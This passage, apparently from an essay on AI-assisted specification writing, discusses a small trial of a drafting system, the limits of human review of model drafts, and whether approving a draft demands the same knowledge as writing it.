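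Weber and Taneja's trial of the system is only an illustration. It used 40 to 60 prompts, and a language model scored the drafts on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved passages from the professional's material, and 0.957 after a structured onboarding had converted that material into descriptions of method and style. Much of the gain therefore came from writing the method down, which is specification. The professional also helped define the six qualities during onboarding, which probably favored the drafts written afterward.

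Observation replaces much of the writing with review. The professional has to recognize poor drafts and correct them. Weber and Taneja point out that a low rate of corrections can mean that the system has become competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading closely. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to find out which. Inventing plausible errors takes about as much knowledge as catching them.

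### Approving a draft

In each of these methods, a person judges something she didn't write. Some people argue that approving a drafted specification takes the same knowledge as writing one. If so, these methods would save typing but wouldn't enable more people to do the work.

The claim is too strong when applied to what the draft contains. Recognizing a requirement is easier than thinking of it, as Polanyi's police witness can match a face she couldn't describe. The students who forgot to mention rounding would have approved "round to two decimal places" at once. A wrong assumption is also easier to question once the draft states it. If the draft says that a scan is in millimeters, the reviewer has something to check, though she still has to know or find out the units.

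The claim is close to right about what the draft leaves out. Suppose a good instruction needs 20 facts and the analyst would think of 14 if she wrote it alone. A model's draft contains 12 of the 20, all correct. If she thinks about the missing eight as hard as she would when writing alone, she adds 70% of them, and the instruction ends up with between 17 and 18 facts. If the draft looks finished and she adds only one, it has 13, fewer than the 14 she would have written alone. The missing eight are also likely to be the difficult ones, such as the client's peculiarities, which she is apt to overlook too.

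None of these studies compared people writing specifications with people approving drafts of the same ones, so nobody knows how many omissions real reviewers catch. None of Ma and colleagues' participants noticed that an explanation didn't fit its own numbers, which is a discouraging comparison.

The analyst can protect herself by listing the points she cares about before she opens the draft, then checking the draft against her list. That takes perhaps ten minutes and uses the same knowledge as writing the instruction. She could also send parts of the draft to people who know things she doesn't. The sales manager can approve the line about how many motors the factory can supply, and the accounts department would probably object to a sales figure that includes returns.
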